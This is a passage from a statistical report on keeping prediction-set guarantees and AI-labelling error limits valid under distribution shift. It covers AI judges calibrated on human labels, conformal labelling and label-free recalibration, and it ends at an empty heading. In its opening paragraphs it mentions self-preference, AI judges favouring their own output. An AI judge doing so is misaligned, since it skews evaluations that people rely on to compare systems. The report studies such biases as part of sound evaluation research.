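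For summaries, Afrin and Shihab counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference, measured by ROUGE-L, reached 0.30. A summary that reverses one fact can easily pass that test. When the overlap was between 0.15 and 0.30, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, decided whether the answer was correct. The instruction-tuned version of that model had written one of the two sets of answers, so those answers were judged by nearly the same model that wrote them. Afrin and Shihab used no human labels. They call the labels on summaries and on one set of factual questions imperfect proxies, and use those two tasks only for robustness checks. They do not measure how many mistakes the judging model shared with the model that wrote the answers.

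Calibrating and testing on the same AI judge's labels would not reveal shared mistakes either. When Wang and colleagues calibrated their hallucination detector, GPT-4o decided which answers were wrong. If GPT-4o also supplies the test labels, the results show only how many of the answers it labelled wrong the detector catches. Wrong answers that GPT-4o accepted would be missing from both sets. This matters because Afrin and Shihab list *self-preference*, a tendency to favour one's own output, among the known biases of AI judges.

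AI labels predict human labels better for some criteria than for others. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) used ratings from four AI judges to build prediction sets for human ratings of summaries, with a coverage target of 90%. For fluency and consistency, the sets averaged 4.47 to 4.99 labels, nearly the whole rating scale, so an AI rating gave almost no information about the human one. For coherence and relevance, they averaged 2.82 to 4.51 labels.

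*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) limits the judge's mistakes in the calibration set. It uses human labels to set a threshold on the judge's uncertainty, so that the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives stays below a limit. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still too uncertain, it leaves the case for human review. The method therefore depends on the human labels being correct.

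### Annotators who legitimately disagree

The CIFAR-10H experiment used a majority vote as the true label. For some questions, such as whether a comment is offensive or how serious a borderline scan is, competent people disagree and there is no underlying correct answer. The hospital then has to decide what its prediction sets should cover.

One option is to define the target as the label that a randomly chosen annotator would give. If a random annotator labels each calibration case, and deployment uses the same pool of annotators, the two sets of labels are exchangeable. The ordinary guarantee then holds without correction, and disagreement between annotators no longer counts as label error. According to Sesia and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Cauchois and colleagues on weak supervision has a similar aim, which they contrast with their own goal of covering a true label.

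The other option is to cover the consensus. A single annotator's labels vary more than the consensus does, so calibrating on them tends to make the sets too large. Similarly, Einbinder and colleagues found that intervals calibrated on the average of 10 people's ratings of photographs were wider than necessary to cover the average of about 200 people's ratings.

Calibrating on consensus labels carries the opposite risk when the goal is to cover individual opinions. Suppose all doctors agree on 80% of scans and split 60 to 40 between two diagnoses on the rest. A model that always returns only the majority diagnosis covers the consensus 100% of the time, but it misses an individual doctor's diagnosis on 40% of the split scans, or 8% of all scans. If the hospital had promised to cover the treating doctor's diagnosis 95% of the time, it would break that promise even though the consensus labels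 showed no errors.

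## Labelling data automatically under an error limit

So far, labels have served to set a threshold, but sometimes they are the end product. For example, a hospital might want a diagnosis for each of 10,000 archived scans so that researchers can use them. Having experts diagnose every scan would be expensive, while an AI model would cost almost nothing but get 20% wrong. Two methods from 2025 let the model do part of the labelling while keeping errors under a set limit. Both have experts label a small random sample and use it to set a cut-off on the model's score, but they differ in which errors they count.

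### Limiting errors in the whole dataset

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents a method that keeps the model's labels where the model is confident and sends the other items to experts. If expert labels are counted as correct, then with probability at least 1−δ, the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is at most α.

Suppose the hospital sorts its 10,000 scans by score, and the AI labels are wrong on 300 of the lowest 6,000, 200 of the next 1,000, and 1,500 of the last 3,000. A 5% limit on 10,000 labels allows 500 wrong ones, so if the hospital knew these counts, it would keep the AI labels on the lowest 7,000 scans. It doesn't know them, so it proceeds as follows.

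1. Draw 1,000 scans at random from the archive and have experts diagnose them.
2. For each candidate cut-off, count the sampled scans that score at or below it and have a wrong AI label. Divide by 1,000 and compute an upper confidence bound on the same share in the whole archive. The bound may fall below the true share with probability at most δ.
3. Move up through the scores and stop at the first one where the bound exceeds α.
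4. Send every scan with that score or a higher one to experts. Keep the AI labels on the rest, except where the sample already has an expert label.

With α = δ = 0.05, an exact binomial bound stays below 5% as long as the sample has at most 38 wrong labels under the cut-off. The hospital therefore sets the cut-off at a point that leaves about 380 wrong model labels in the archive, and keeps the model's labels on roughly 6,400 scans instead of 7,000.

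The procedure computes thousands of bounds but needs no correction for multiple testing. It can exceed the error limit only if it passes the lowest score at which the true share of errors exceeds α. That happens only if the bound at that score is below the true share, which has probability at most δ. Fixed sequence testing needs no correction for the same reason.

Candès and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on three text datasets and with an image classifier on two versions of ImageNet, using α = δ = 0.05. The table compares it with a rule that keeps every label whose stated uncertainty is below 10%. The method's reported error is the 95th percentile over 1,000 runs, so it should be at most 5%.

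| Dataset | Error of AI labels alone | Expert labels saved | Error | Saved by the simple rule | Error of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 62.5% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% | 60.3% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet v2 | 35.3% | 39.1% | 4.7% | 46.1% | 4.3% |

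The simple rule did better on three of the five datasets because it needs no labelled sample. But it exceeded the error limit on the other two, and nobody could have identified those two without expert labels. Replacing the exact bound with a normal approximation saved a few more labels but raised the 95th percentile of the error to between 5.1% and 5.9%.

How many expert labels are saved depends on how well the uncertainty scores separate right labels from wrong ones. In labelling the political bias of articles, GPT-4o alone saved 13.8% of expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8.4%. A trained router that chose between the two models for each article and learned a better uncertainty score saved 41.6%.

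This guarantee suits someone who will use the dataset as a whole. The error rate among the AI labels can be much higher than the overall rate, which also counts the expert labels. On political bias, the simple rule kept AI labels on 17.8% of the articles and produced errors in 3.0% of the dataset, so about one AI label in six was wrong.

### Limiting errors among the accepted AI labels

A researcher who will train a model only on the AI labels needs a limit on the errors among those labels. The *false labelling rate* is the expected share of wrong labels among the AI labels that a procedure accepts, counted as zero if it accepts none. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) limits this rate with a method called Conformal Labeling. For each label, the method tests the hypothesis that the label is wrong, and it accepts the label if the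 test rejects that hypothesis.

1. Draw n items at random from the pool and have experts label them. Let n₀ be the number that the model got wrong.
2. For each of the N remaining items, count the wrongly labelled sample items with a lower score. Add a random number between 0 and 1, which also settles ties, and divide by n₀ + 1. The result is the item's p-value. It is small if few known mistakes looked as safe as this label.
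3. Sort the p-values. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most (αk/N) × (n+1)/(n₀+1), and accept the k labels with the smallest p-values.

Without its last factor, step 3 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which holds the false labelling rate at α times the share of wrong labels in the pool. If the model is wrong on 20% of items, a 5% target becomes a 1% target, and the procedure discards many good labels. The factor (n+1)/(n₀+1) estimates one over the model's error rate, which restores the intended level.

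Suppose the model mislabelled 199 of 1,000 scans sampled from the archive. The factor is then 1,001/200, or about 5. The hospital can accept the labels on 5,400 of the remaining 9,000 scans if the 5,400th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.15. Wrong labels have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 15% of the 1,800 wrong labels are accepted. That is 270 labels, or 5% of those accepted.

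The proof must account for the factor being an estimate. For given counts of wrong labels, the false labelling rate is at most α × (share wrong among the N items) × (n+1)/(n₀+1). If the model is wrong with probability π, the product of the last two terms averages exactly 1 − (1−π)ⁿ⁺¹, which is below 1, so the overall false labelling rate is below α.

Both the p-value and the limit in step 3 contain n₀ + 1, which cancels, leaving the unweighted form of Jin and Candès's conformal selection with random tie-breaking. Huang and colleagues, however, describe conformal selection as a different method that does not allow the correction. Their experiments show large gains over the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applied to their own p-values without the correction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with Qwen3-32B and a 10% target, the corrected method accepted 82.9% of the correct labels and the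 uncorrected one 12.9%. These gains do not show an advantage over conformal selection, which already includes the correction.

With 1,000 expert labels and a 10% target, the method kept the false labelling rate between 9.8% and 10.0% in all twelve tests on images and multiple-choice questions, though the tasks varied widely in difficulty. The share of labels it accepted ranged from 20% for a weak image model to 80% for Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU.

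These rates are averages over repeated runs, but a user labels a dataset only once. On MMLU with 1,000 calibration questions, the share of wrong labels exceeded the 10% target in 48% of runs, though it was at most 11.4% in nine runs out of ten. That nine-in-ten limit rose to 13.9% with 100 calibration questions and 21.4% with ten. With a small sample, the rule can also accept too many labels. If 19 sampled items contain no mistakes and the target is 5%, it accepts every label in the pool, yet a model that is wrong 10% of the time has a 13.5% chance of getting 19 items in a row right. The average still meets the target because the rule accepts far fewer labels in most other runs.

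The error limit can hold for the whole pool but not for every part of it. On MMLU, the error rate among accepted labels met the target overall but exceeded it on machine-learning questions. Running the method separately for each subject fixed this.

### A calibration set drawn from the pool itself

All the scans in an archive already exist, so the hospital can draw its calibration scans at random from the same 10,000 scans it wants to label. The sample then differs from the pool only by chance, which the guarantees allow for. The hospital cannot do this when it sets a threshold for future patients, because it cannot sample them in advance.

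Candès and colleagues assume no distribution for the data. They treat the dataset as fixed, so the only randomness in their guarantee comes from drawing the sample. A hospital's archive could combine data from five scanners and thirty years of changing disease, and the model could have been trained on patients from another country. If the model suits the archive badly, the hospital needs more expert labels, but the error limit still holds.

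Conformal Labeling's theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, but randomly splitting a fixed archive only makes the items exchangeable. The bound still holds because, for a fixed pool, the average of (share wrong among the remaining items) × (n+1)/(n₀+1) is also at most 1.

The sampling removes any shift between the calibration items and the pool, but it does not remove the experts' mistakes, and both methods treat the experts' labels as correct. It also guarantees nothing about scans outside the archive.

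### How the match is lost

A random sample from an archive does not represent next month's scans or a second hospital's archive, because the sample included neither. At a fixed cut-off that accepts 60% of items, a shift of total variation distance 0.05 can add up to 0.05/0.6, or 8.3 percentage points, to the share of wrong labels among those accepted. The remedy is to draw a new random sample from each batch, or a single sample from all the batches together if labelling can wait until they have all arrived.

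A new model or prompt also makes the old cut-off unreliable, but the hospital can reuse the experts' 1,000 diagnoses to set a new one. Huang and colleagues recalibrated Qwen3-32B for each of three prompts on MMLU, and the false labelling rate was between 9.9% and 10.0% every time.

Experts can easily bias the sample without noticing, by labelling the scans at the top of the list, those that already have a report, or those they can diagnose quickly. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of the 8,000 easy scans and 60% of the 2,000 hard ones, or 20% overall. If the experts skip the hard scans, the error rate in the sample is 10%, so the correction factor is 10 instead of 5. If wrong labels on easy and hard scans have similar scores, the false labelling rate is then 10% against a target of 5%. Replacing each skipped scan with an easier one causes the same problem. It is safe to keep skipped scans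 in the sample and count the model's labels on them as wrong, though the procedure then accepts fewer labels.

Labelling in rounds can also break the guarantee. Huang and colleagues used their method in a system that repeatedly retrains a classifier of handwritten digits, asks for more expert labels and accepts another group of AI labels. The error rate among the accepted labels was 5.6%, above the 5% target. They suggest that later rounds may no longer meet the assumption of independent draws, and that limiting the error rate in each round does not limit it across all rounds combined.

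### The brightness test

Huang and colleagues also tested a deliberate mismatch by calibrating a ResNet-34 classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then having it label versions brightened by five increasing amounts. The fourth column below is this report's calculation from their accuracy figures, explained after the table.

| Brightening | Model accuracy | False labelling rate, 5% target | Calculated from the outdated error rate alone | Correct labels accepted, 5% target | False labelling rate, 10% target |
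|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 72.3% | 9.9% |
| Level 1 | 69.0% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 65.1% | 11.7% |
| Level 2 | 67.2% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 63.6% | 11.8% |
| Level 3 | 64.2% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 61.5% | 11.7% |
| Level 4 | 59.3% | 5.6% | 7.6% | 57.3% | 11.7% |
| Level 5 | 52.8% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 53.9% | 11.8% |

The method's correction factor assumes that the model is still wrong on 26.7% of images, as it was on the ordinary ones, but at level 5 it is wrong on 47.3%. If the p-values of wrong labels were still spread evenly between 0 and 1, the false labelling rate would be about 8.8% (5% × 47.3/26.7) with a 5% target and 17.7% with a 10% target.

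At level 1 this calculation explains nearly all of the excess. At level 5 the actual rate is far below the calculated one, because wrong labels fell under the cut-off only about two-thirds as often as the calculation assumes. This is probably because the model became less confident as it became less accurate. Its mistakes would then have had higher scores, and a larger share of them would have been left out, nearly making up for their greater number.

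The tradeoff was fewer usable labels. With the 5% target, the method accepted 72.3% of the correct labels on ordinary images and 53.9% at level 5. The model also produced fewer correct labels at level 5, so the number of correct labels accepted per 100 images fell from about 53 to 28. With the 10% target, it fell from about 58 to 38.

Huang and colleagues call the method "empirically robust to moderate distribution shift", but state that their theorem does not cover this case. The false labelling rate stayed within two points of its target while accuracy dropped by 20 points. But all ten results on brightened images exceed their targets, which are meant to be upper limits, by 0.6 to 0.9 points at 5% and by 1.7 to 1.8 points at 10%. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the results are averages over repeated runs and the averages without brightening were on target.

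One corruption, one classifier and one dataset are also too little to support a general claim. Brightening appears to be an easier shift to handle, since it lowered confidence along with accuracy. With the step-by-step prompt described earlier, by contrast, many wrong answers had low uncertainty scores, and the error rate among the answers given was twice its limit. Conformal Labeling would not protect against such a shift. Weighted conformal selection would, but only if the inputs alone had changed and the weights were correct.

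### AI judges calibrated on human labels

Sometimes the user needs only an overall figure, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct, rather than a label for each answer. An *AI judge*, a language model that grades answers, can mark thousands of them. The raw share it marks correct is biased, because it passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the total with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. People grade a calibration set, which gives the judge's sensitivity q₁ (the share of right answers it passes) and its specificity q₀ (the share of wrong answers it fails). If the judge passes a share p of the new answers, the estimated share of correct answers is

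(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The same calculation gave the prevalence of pneumonia from the number of coughing patients. If a judge has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, and a chatbot is right half the time, the judge passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of the answers. The formula then gives (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 50%, which is the chatbot's actual accuracy.

The correction still works when the share of correct answers in the calibration set differs from the share in the new data. Suppose the people graded answers from an easier set, of which 75% were correct. Three other estimates then go wrong:

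- The share correct in the calibration set itself is 75%.
- *Prediction-powered inference* adds the average gap between human and judge grades in the calibration set to the judge's new total. The judge passes exactly 75% of the calibration answers, so the gap is zero and the estimate stays at 60%.
- A third method uses the chance that a passed or failed answer is really correct. In the calibration set these chances are 90% and 30%, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%.

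The formula still gives 50%, because it uses only the judge's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers, measured separately. Lee and colleagues compared five estimates in simulations, including the judge's raw total, and only this one stayed unbiased as the calibration accuracy varied. It assumes label shift, so both error rates must be the same as before.

The correction also needs a good judge, because the width of its confidence interval is proportional to 1/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). A judge barely better than guessing gives an interval too wide to be useful. If the judge above passes 30% of a very large test set, it takes about 200 human grades to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points. The same number of human grades could instead go directly to a random sample of the new answers. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users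 vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and grading the new answers directly was more precise in every case. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the calibrated judge was more precise.

### Reusing one judge for several models

Human grades are expensive. Measuring a judge's error rates on one chatbot's answers and applying them to every other chatbot reduces the number needed, but this is safe only if the judge grades all the chatbots equally well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption with two chatbots, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each chatbot's reasoning without its final answer. The benchmark's answer key determined which answers were correct.

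The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The correction with shared error rates used calibration labels for Qwen's answers only. The last column uses a refined version of prediction-powered inference with the same total number of labels, split between the two chatbots.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw judge | Corrected, shared error rates | Each chatbot's own labels |
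|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology the correction made the comparison worse. Gemma was the better chatbot, but the corrected estimates put it 22 to 33 points behind, with 95% intervals entirely below zero. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers overall, and correcting that figure with Qwen's error rates gives an accuracy of about 24%, compared with a true accuracy of 76.6%.

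When two chatbots share the same error rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1. If the judge favours one chatbot, the division enlarges that bias along with any real difference. For Mistral Large on Qwen's biology answers, J was 0.38, so the correction multiplied the raw difference by 2.6.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each chatbot before sharing a calibration set. In biology, this check would have flagged the problem, since J was 0.29 to 0.35 lower for Gemma than for Qwen. In maths, the measured gap in J was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction still made Gemma look worse, with intervals that excluded the true difference, which was close to zero. The check also needs human labels for both chatbots, which sharing was meant to avoid.

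Separate labels for each chatbot gave better estimates, which were close to the truth in maths. In biology the estimates had the right sign but were about ten points too high, and with Mistral Large as the judge the interval excluded the true difference. The evidence comes from one benchmark and two small chatbots, and results on law and engineering questions were more mixed. These results show that sharing labels between chatbots can reverse a ranking, but not how often it does.

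These results fit those of Lee and colleagues. Their correction still works when the share of right answers changes, but not when the judge treats right answers differently. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, fails when the calibration answers are easier or harder than the new ones. Fiedler avoided this problem by drawing each chatbot's calibration questions at random from the same set as the test questions, as both labelling methods do.

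A compromise that needs less labelling is to reuse the calibration and check it with a few labels for each new system. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) learn a mapping from a judge's scores to trusted grades on one chatbot's answers. For each new chatbot, they collect a small sample of trusted grades and test whether the average gap between grade and prediction is zero. On 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the mapping carried over to a copy of the original chatbot, a premium model and a version with an engineered prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful chatbot, whose true average grade was 0.31 below the prediction. Every chatbot received the same prompts, so a check on the inputs would have missed this failure. The trusted grades came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the experiment does not show how well the mapping carries over to human judgement.

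A gap of 0.31 is easy to detect. But if the gaps between grade and prediction have a standard deviation of 0.4, the test misses a true average gap of 0.05 about three times in four with a sample of 100 grades. Differences between good chatbots are often no larger than 0.05. Landesberg and Narayan also offer an estimate that adds the average gap in a sample of trusted grades to the average prediction. If the sample is drawn at random from the new chatbot's own answers, this estimate corrects for a gap even when it is too small for the test to detect.

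## What unlabelled data can and cannot show

Often the user has only the old calibration set and many new inputs, with no trusted grades or other labels for those inputs yet. Different shifts can then produce identical unlabelled records, as in the cough example. Han and colleagues calculate how much this ambiguity limits a method that uses no new labels, even with unlimited calibration data and unlimited new inputs.

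### One set of records, two thresholds

Their four-step argument concerns prediction sets that must contain the true label at least 1−α of the time within every class, not just on average.

1. The user knows exactly how inputs and labels were distributed in the old data, and exactly how the new inputs are distributed. Nothing restricts how the new labels relate to the new inputs.
2. Some new inputs form a region A where one class always has a high score. In another region, B, most scores for that class are lower.
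3. The class may occur only in B, or it may also account for every case in A. Both possibilities fit everything the user knows, but the second requires a higher threshold.
4. A method that uses no new labels produces the same prediction sets either way. If it covers the class under both possibilities, its sets are needlessly large under one of them.

Suppose 10% of the hospital's new scans show an unfamiliar shadow, and the model gives these scans a low probability of pneumonia. Another 10% of patients have pneumonia with a typical scan. The shadow is either harmless or a sign of pneumonia in every patient who has it. If it means pneumonia, half of all pneumonia patients have it. Covering every typical case then gives only 50% coverage, so to reach 90% the method must also list pneumonia on at least 80% of the scans with a shadow. If the shadow is harmless, at least 8% of the hospital's patients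 have pneumonia on their list unnecessarily. A method that leaves these entries out covers at most 50% of pneumonia patients if the shadow means pneumonia.

In general, prediction sets must include at least m(θ−α)/θ extra labels per case on average, where m is the share of new inputs in region A and θ is the share of the class that would lie there. Here that is 0.1 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.08. More unlabelled scans would give a more precise estimate of the share with a shadow, but that share is 10% under both possibilities. Choosing sets at random doesn't help, because the random choices also have the same distribution under both.

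Overall coverage has the same problem. Suppose 30% of new scans could all show one disease or all show another, and unlabelled data can't distinguish the two cases. A method with 90% overall coverage can leave each disease off its list for at most a third of those scans, so it has to list both diseases for at least a third of them.

### Assumptions that rule out one of the possibilities

This is a worst-case result. It proves that unlabelled data cannot settle the question in general, but a particular hospital may not face such a pair of possibilities. Han and colleagues state that the result does not apply under covariate shift, label shift or a limit on how much more common any kind of case can become, because each of these assumptions restricts what the unseen labels can be.

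Under covariate shift, we can learn whether the shadow means pneumonia from old patients who had the same one, if the old data include any. Under label shift, the same share of pneumonia patients have the shadow as before. For the third kind of restriction, suppose 0.5% of old patients had both pneumonia and the shadow, and no kind of case has become more than five times as common. Then at most 2.5% of new patients have both, which rules out the 10% in the example.

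The user has to choose the right assumption about the type of shift. Han and colleagues simulated pure label shift with 10 and 60 classes and a 90% coverage target. Separate thresholds for each class, set on the old data, kept coverage of the weakest class between 88.7% and 89.2%. Weights based on how the inputs had changed, which would suit covariate shift, left coverage of the weakest class between 79.9% and 86.5%.

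Defenders of label-free methods can argue that real shifts are rarely as difficult as the worst case. When photographs are blurred, for example, a classifier's confidence usually falls along with its accuracy, and confidence can be measured without labels. Several methods rely on such patterns.

### Recalibrating from the model's confidence

If a threshold is too low for the new data, calibrating at a stricter level would have avoided the problem. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, estimate that level from the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its first choice.

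1. Find the confidence below which a share α of the new inputs falls.
2. Find the share of the old calibration inputs that falls below the same confidence. Call it β.
3. Calibrate on the old labelled cases at level β instead of α.

If 10% of the new scans have a confidence below 0.40 but only 3% of the old ones did, the hospital takes the 97th percentile of the old scores instead of the 90th. Yilmaz and Heckel also compute a second estimate of β from the most confident inputs and use the smaller of the two, because neural networks tend to be overconfident and may produce few low confidence values.

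The method assumes that the share of low-confidence inputs and the share of missed labels rise together. Yilmaz and Heckel prove that, given enough data, it reaches the target in a simple model of shift with two classes and two features. One feature always indicates the right class and the other usually does. The shift changes how often the second feature indicates the wrong class. All low-confidence inputs and all misses come from those cases, so both shares grow in proportion.

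In their experiments, thresholds set for 90% coverage on ImageNet photographs gave 64% coverage on sketches of the same objects with one score, and 38% with another score that produces smaller sets. Recalibration almost restored 90% coverage on several shifts, including new photographs, artwork and unfamiliar breeds of familiar animals. It did much better than networks trained on 90 artificially corrupted datasets to predict the right threshold. On diagrams and infographics, it slightly outperformed likelihood-ratio weighting when the old data were only photographs, but weighting did better when the old data covered all six image styles.

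Yilmaz and Heckel say that no method can guarantee coverage from unlabelled data in general. Theirs can also lower coverage when the model becomes more confident on the new data, because both estimates of β then exceed α and the threshold falls. On the shipping-conditions task in Lee's supply-chain data, the model became more confident while coverage fell sharply, so this correction would probably have lowered coverage further.

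### Calibrating on the model's own labels

Another option is to treat the model's first choice as the true label of each new input and calibrate on these *pseudo-labels*. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove a lower limit on the resulting coverage:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − L − G·D.

L is the model's average loss on old labelled data, where a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer that only narrowly beat another class counts as a fraction. D is the average distance that inputs of a given class have moved, and G is the fastest rate at which the model's margin between classes can change with the input. The sets contain the model's first choice at least 1−α of the time, so their coverage of the true label is at least 1−α minus the model's error rate on the new data. That error rate is at most L +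 G·D. With α = 0.20, L = 0.15 and G·D = 0.10, coverage is at least 55%.

The limit requires that each class is as common as before and that its inputs have moved only a bounded distance, as when a sensor ages. The model's first choice has the lowest score of any label, so using first choices as pseudo-labels makes the threshold too low. This is why the limit is always below the target. With the score that Siahkali and colleagues use, every prediction set contains either the first choice alone or nothing, so coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy.

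They therefore replace the pseudo-label with a random label wherever the model's uncertainty exceeds a cut-off. Random labels usually have higher scores, which raise the threshold. The user tunes the cut-off on old labelled data. They prove that coverage is never lower than with plain pseudo-labels, but not that it reaches the target.

The tests used images with changed appearance and added noise, with a coverage target of 80%. The table gives coverage in percent, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

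| Images and noise | Old threshold | Plain pseudo-labels | With random labels | Threshold from true new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, weak | 72.1 (0.7) | 78.4 (0.8) | 90.1 (1.0) | 79.8 (0.8) |
| MNIST, strong | 23.9 (0.4) | 33.4 (0.8) | 52.5 (2.3) | 80.3 (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, weak | 75.9 (0.9) | 70.0 (0.8) | 90.1 (1.5) | 80.2 (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 30.0 (0.8) | 29.1 (0.8) | 78.4 (4.8) | 80.0 (5.1) |
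| CIFAR-100, weak | 75.4 (4.5) | 42.0 (0.8) | 93.1 (15.2) | 79.6 (5.8) |
| CIFAR-100, strong | 56.0 (5.0) | 26.4 (0.8) | 86.1 (24.6) | 79.7 (17.1) |

Plain pseudo-labels did worse than the old threshold in four of the six rows. Adding random labels helped in every row, and raised coverage on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 30% to 78%. But the resulting coverage ranged from 27 points below the target to 13 points above it, and nobody could have predicted the error from unlabelled images. The noise also left the class frequencies unchanged, as the theory requires.

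### Optimal-transport estimates of the lost coverage

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses optimal transport, the mathematics behind the Wasserstein distance, to limit the *total coverage gap*. This gap is the average change in coverage over all target levels from 0 to 1.

The true label of a new input is unknown, but the classifier scores every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest of those scores. At any threshold, coverage is therefore at most the share of prediction sets that contain at least one label, and at least the share that contain every label. If coverage was 90% on the old data and these limits are 5% and 70% on the new data, coverage has fallen by 20 to 85 points. Averaging the worst-case gap (85 points in this example) over the thresholds gives an upper limit on the total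 gap without any new labels.

Such a limit is usually too loose to report as an estimate of the loss. Correia and Louizos instead search for weights on the old calibration cases that make the limit as small as possible, then use those weights to compute the threshold. They also try a narrower pair of limits. One comes from labels drawn uniformly at random, as if the model had no predictive power, and the other from labels drawn according to the model's own probabilities, as if those were correct. The true scores usually lie between the two, but this isn't guaranteed.

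They used 300 labelled old images and 300 unlabelled new ones, and aimed for 90% coverage. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from camera traps, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs. The table gives average coverage in percent, with average set size in brackets. Entropy scaling, a method by Kasa and colleagues, adjusts the sets according to the model's uncertainty on the new inputs.

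| Method | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, mild | ImageNet-C, severe | Severe, with label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6 (24) | 78.7 (3) | 29.8 (3) | 29.8 (3) |
| Estimated likelihood ratios | 80.3 (26) | 84.0 (5) | 48.2 (29) | 47.9 (29) |
| Entropy scaling | 95.2 (80) | 96.6 (42) | 86.1 (282) | 31.2 (4) |
| Transport, lowest and highest scores | 85.2 (38) | 92.7 (18) | 74.7 (151) | 75.3 (150) |
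| Transport, model and random labels | 88.2 (46) | 94.8 (29) | 84.0 (266) | 84.5 (267) |
| Threshold from true new labels | 90.0 (52) | 89.8 (11) | 89.7 (339) | 90.5 (349) |

The best evidence for label-free correction probably comes from severely corrupted images, where the narrower transport limits raised coverage from 30% to 84% with or without label shift. Entropy scaling did slightly better without label shift but had almost no effect with it.

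When the shift is small, the correction can make the sets larger than they need to be. On mildly corrupted images, the same transport method produced sets of 29 labels when 11 would have been enough. Correia and Louizos warn that with little or no shift, the old threshold may be better than the corrected one, and they advise checking for a shift first. Under the severe shift in the last row, even a threshold set on true labels produces sets of about 340 of the 1,000 classes, so the hospital would need a better classifier.

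All three approaches do well when a shift changes the model's probabilities, which is likely with the corrupted or restyled images used in most of the tests. If only the diagnosis that goes with a given scan changes, the probabilities stay the same, and all three would return exactly the same sets as without the shift.

### Empty prediction sets as a warning

An empty prediction set always misses the true label, so coverage cannot exceed the share of non-empty sets. Without a shift, the share of empty sets is at most α on average. If far more are empty, the user knows without any labels that the guarantee has failed.

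Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, reported an extreme example. Li trained six language models to sort network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks, then calibrated each model on one of two datasets and ran it on the other, in both directions. In all 12 tests, none of the 2,000 prediction sets contained the true category, and between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. On traffic from the models' own datasets, only about 4% were empty.

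The cause was a very strict threshold, which calibration set because the models were almost certain about familiar traffic. One model, Qwen-3 32B, had to give a category a probability of at least 0.988 to list it. On unfamiliar traffic, the highest probability it gave to any true category was 0.866.

Empty sets show that the threshold has failed, but not whether the model is still useful. All of Gemma-2 9B's prediction sets were empty in one direction of the shift, and 96% were empty in the other. Its first choice was right 78% of the time in the first direction and 0.6% in the second. An operator who responded by always listing the first choice could not have told, without labels, whether the resulting classifier was mediocre or useless.

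The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence, because a model that is confidently wrong lists a wrong label and its sets look normal. In the tests by Siahkali and colleagues, strong noise on CIFAR-10 images cut coverage at the old threshold from 76% to 30%, while the average set shrank only from 0.91 labels to 0.83. On CIFAR-100, coverage fell from 75% to 56% and the sets grew slightly. A warning can also understate the loss of coverage. After the change of sensor in the action-recognition data, the average set size of 0.72 meant that coverage was at most 72%, but actual coverage was 50%.

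Recalibrating on unlabelled data can also stop empty prediction sets from being a warning sign of shift. Siahkali and colleagues prove that with plain pseudo-labels and their score, the share of empty sets stays at about α under any shift. In their table, about 20% of sets were empty in every row, as expected with an 80% coverage target, while coverage ranged from 78% down to 26%.

Other changes that can be detected without labels, such as a shift in the inputs or in the mix of predictions, can also trigger an alarm when coverage still holds, as happened with Lee's detectors on the sales-office task.

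### A fresh labelled audit

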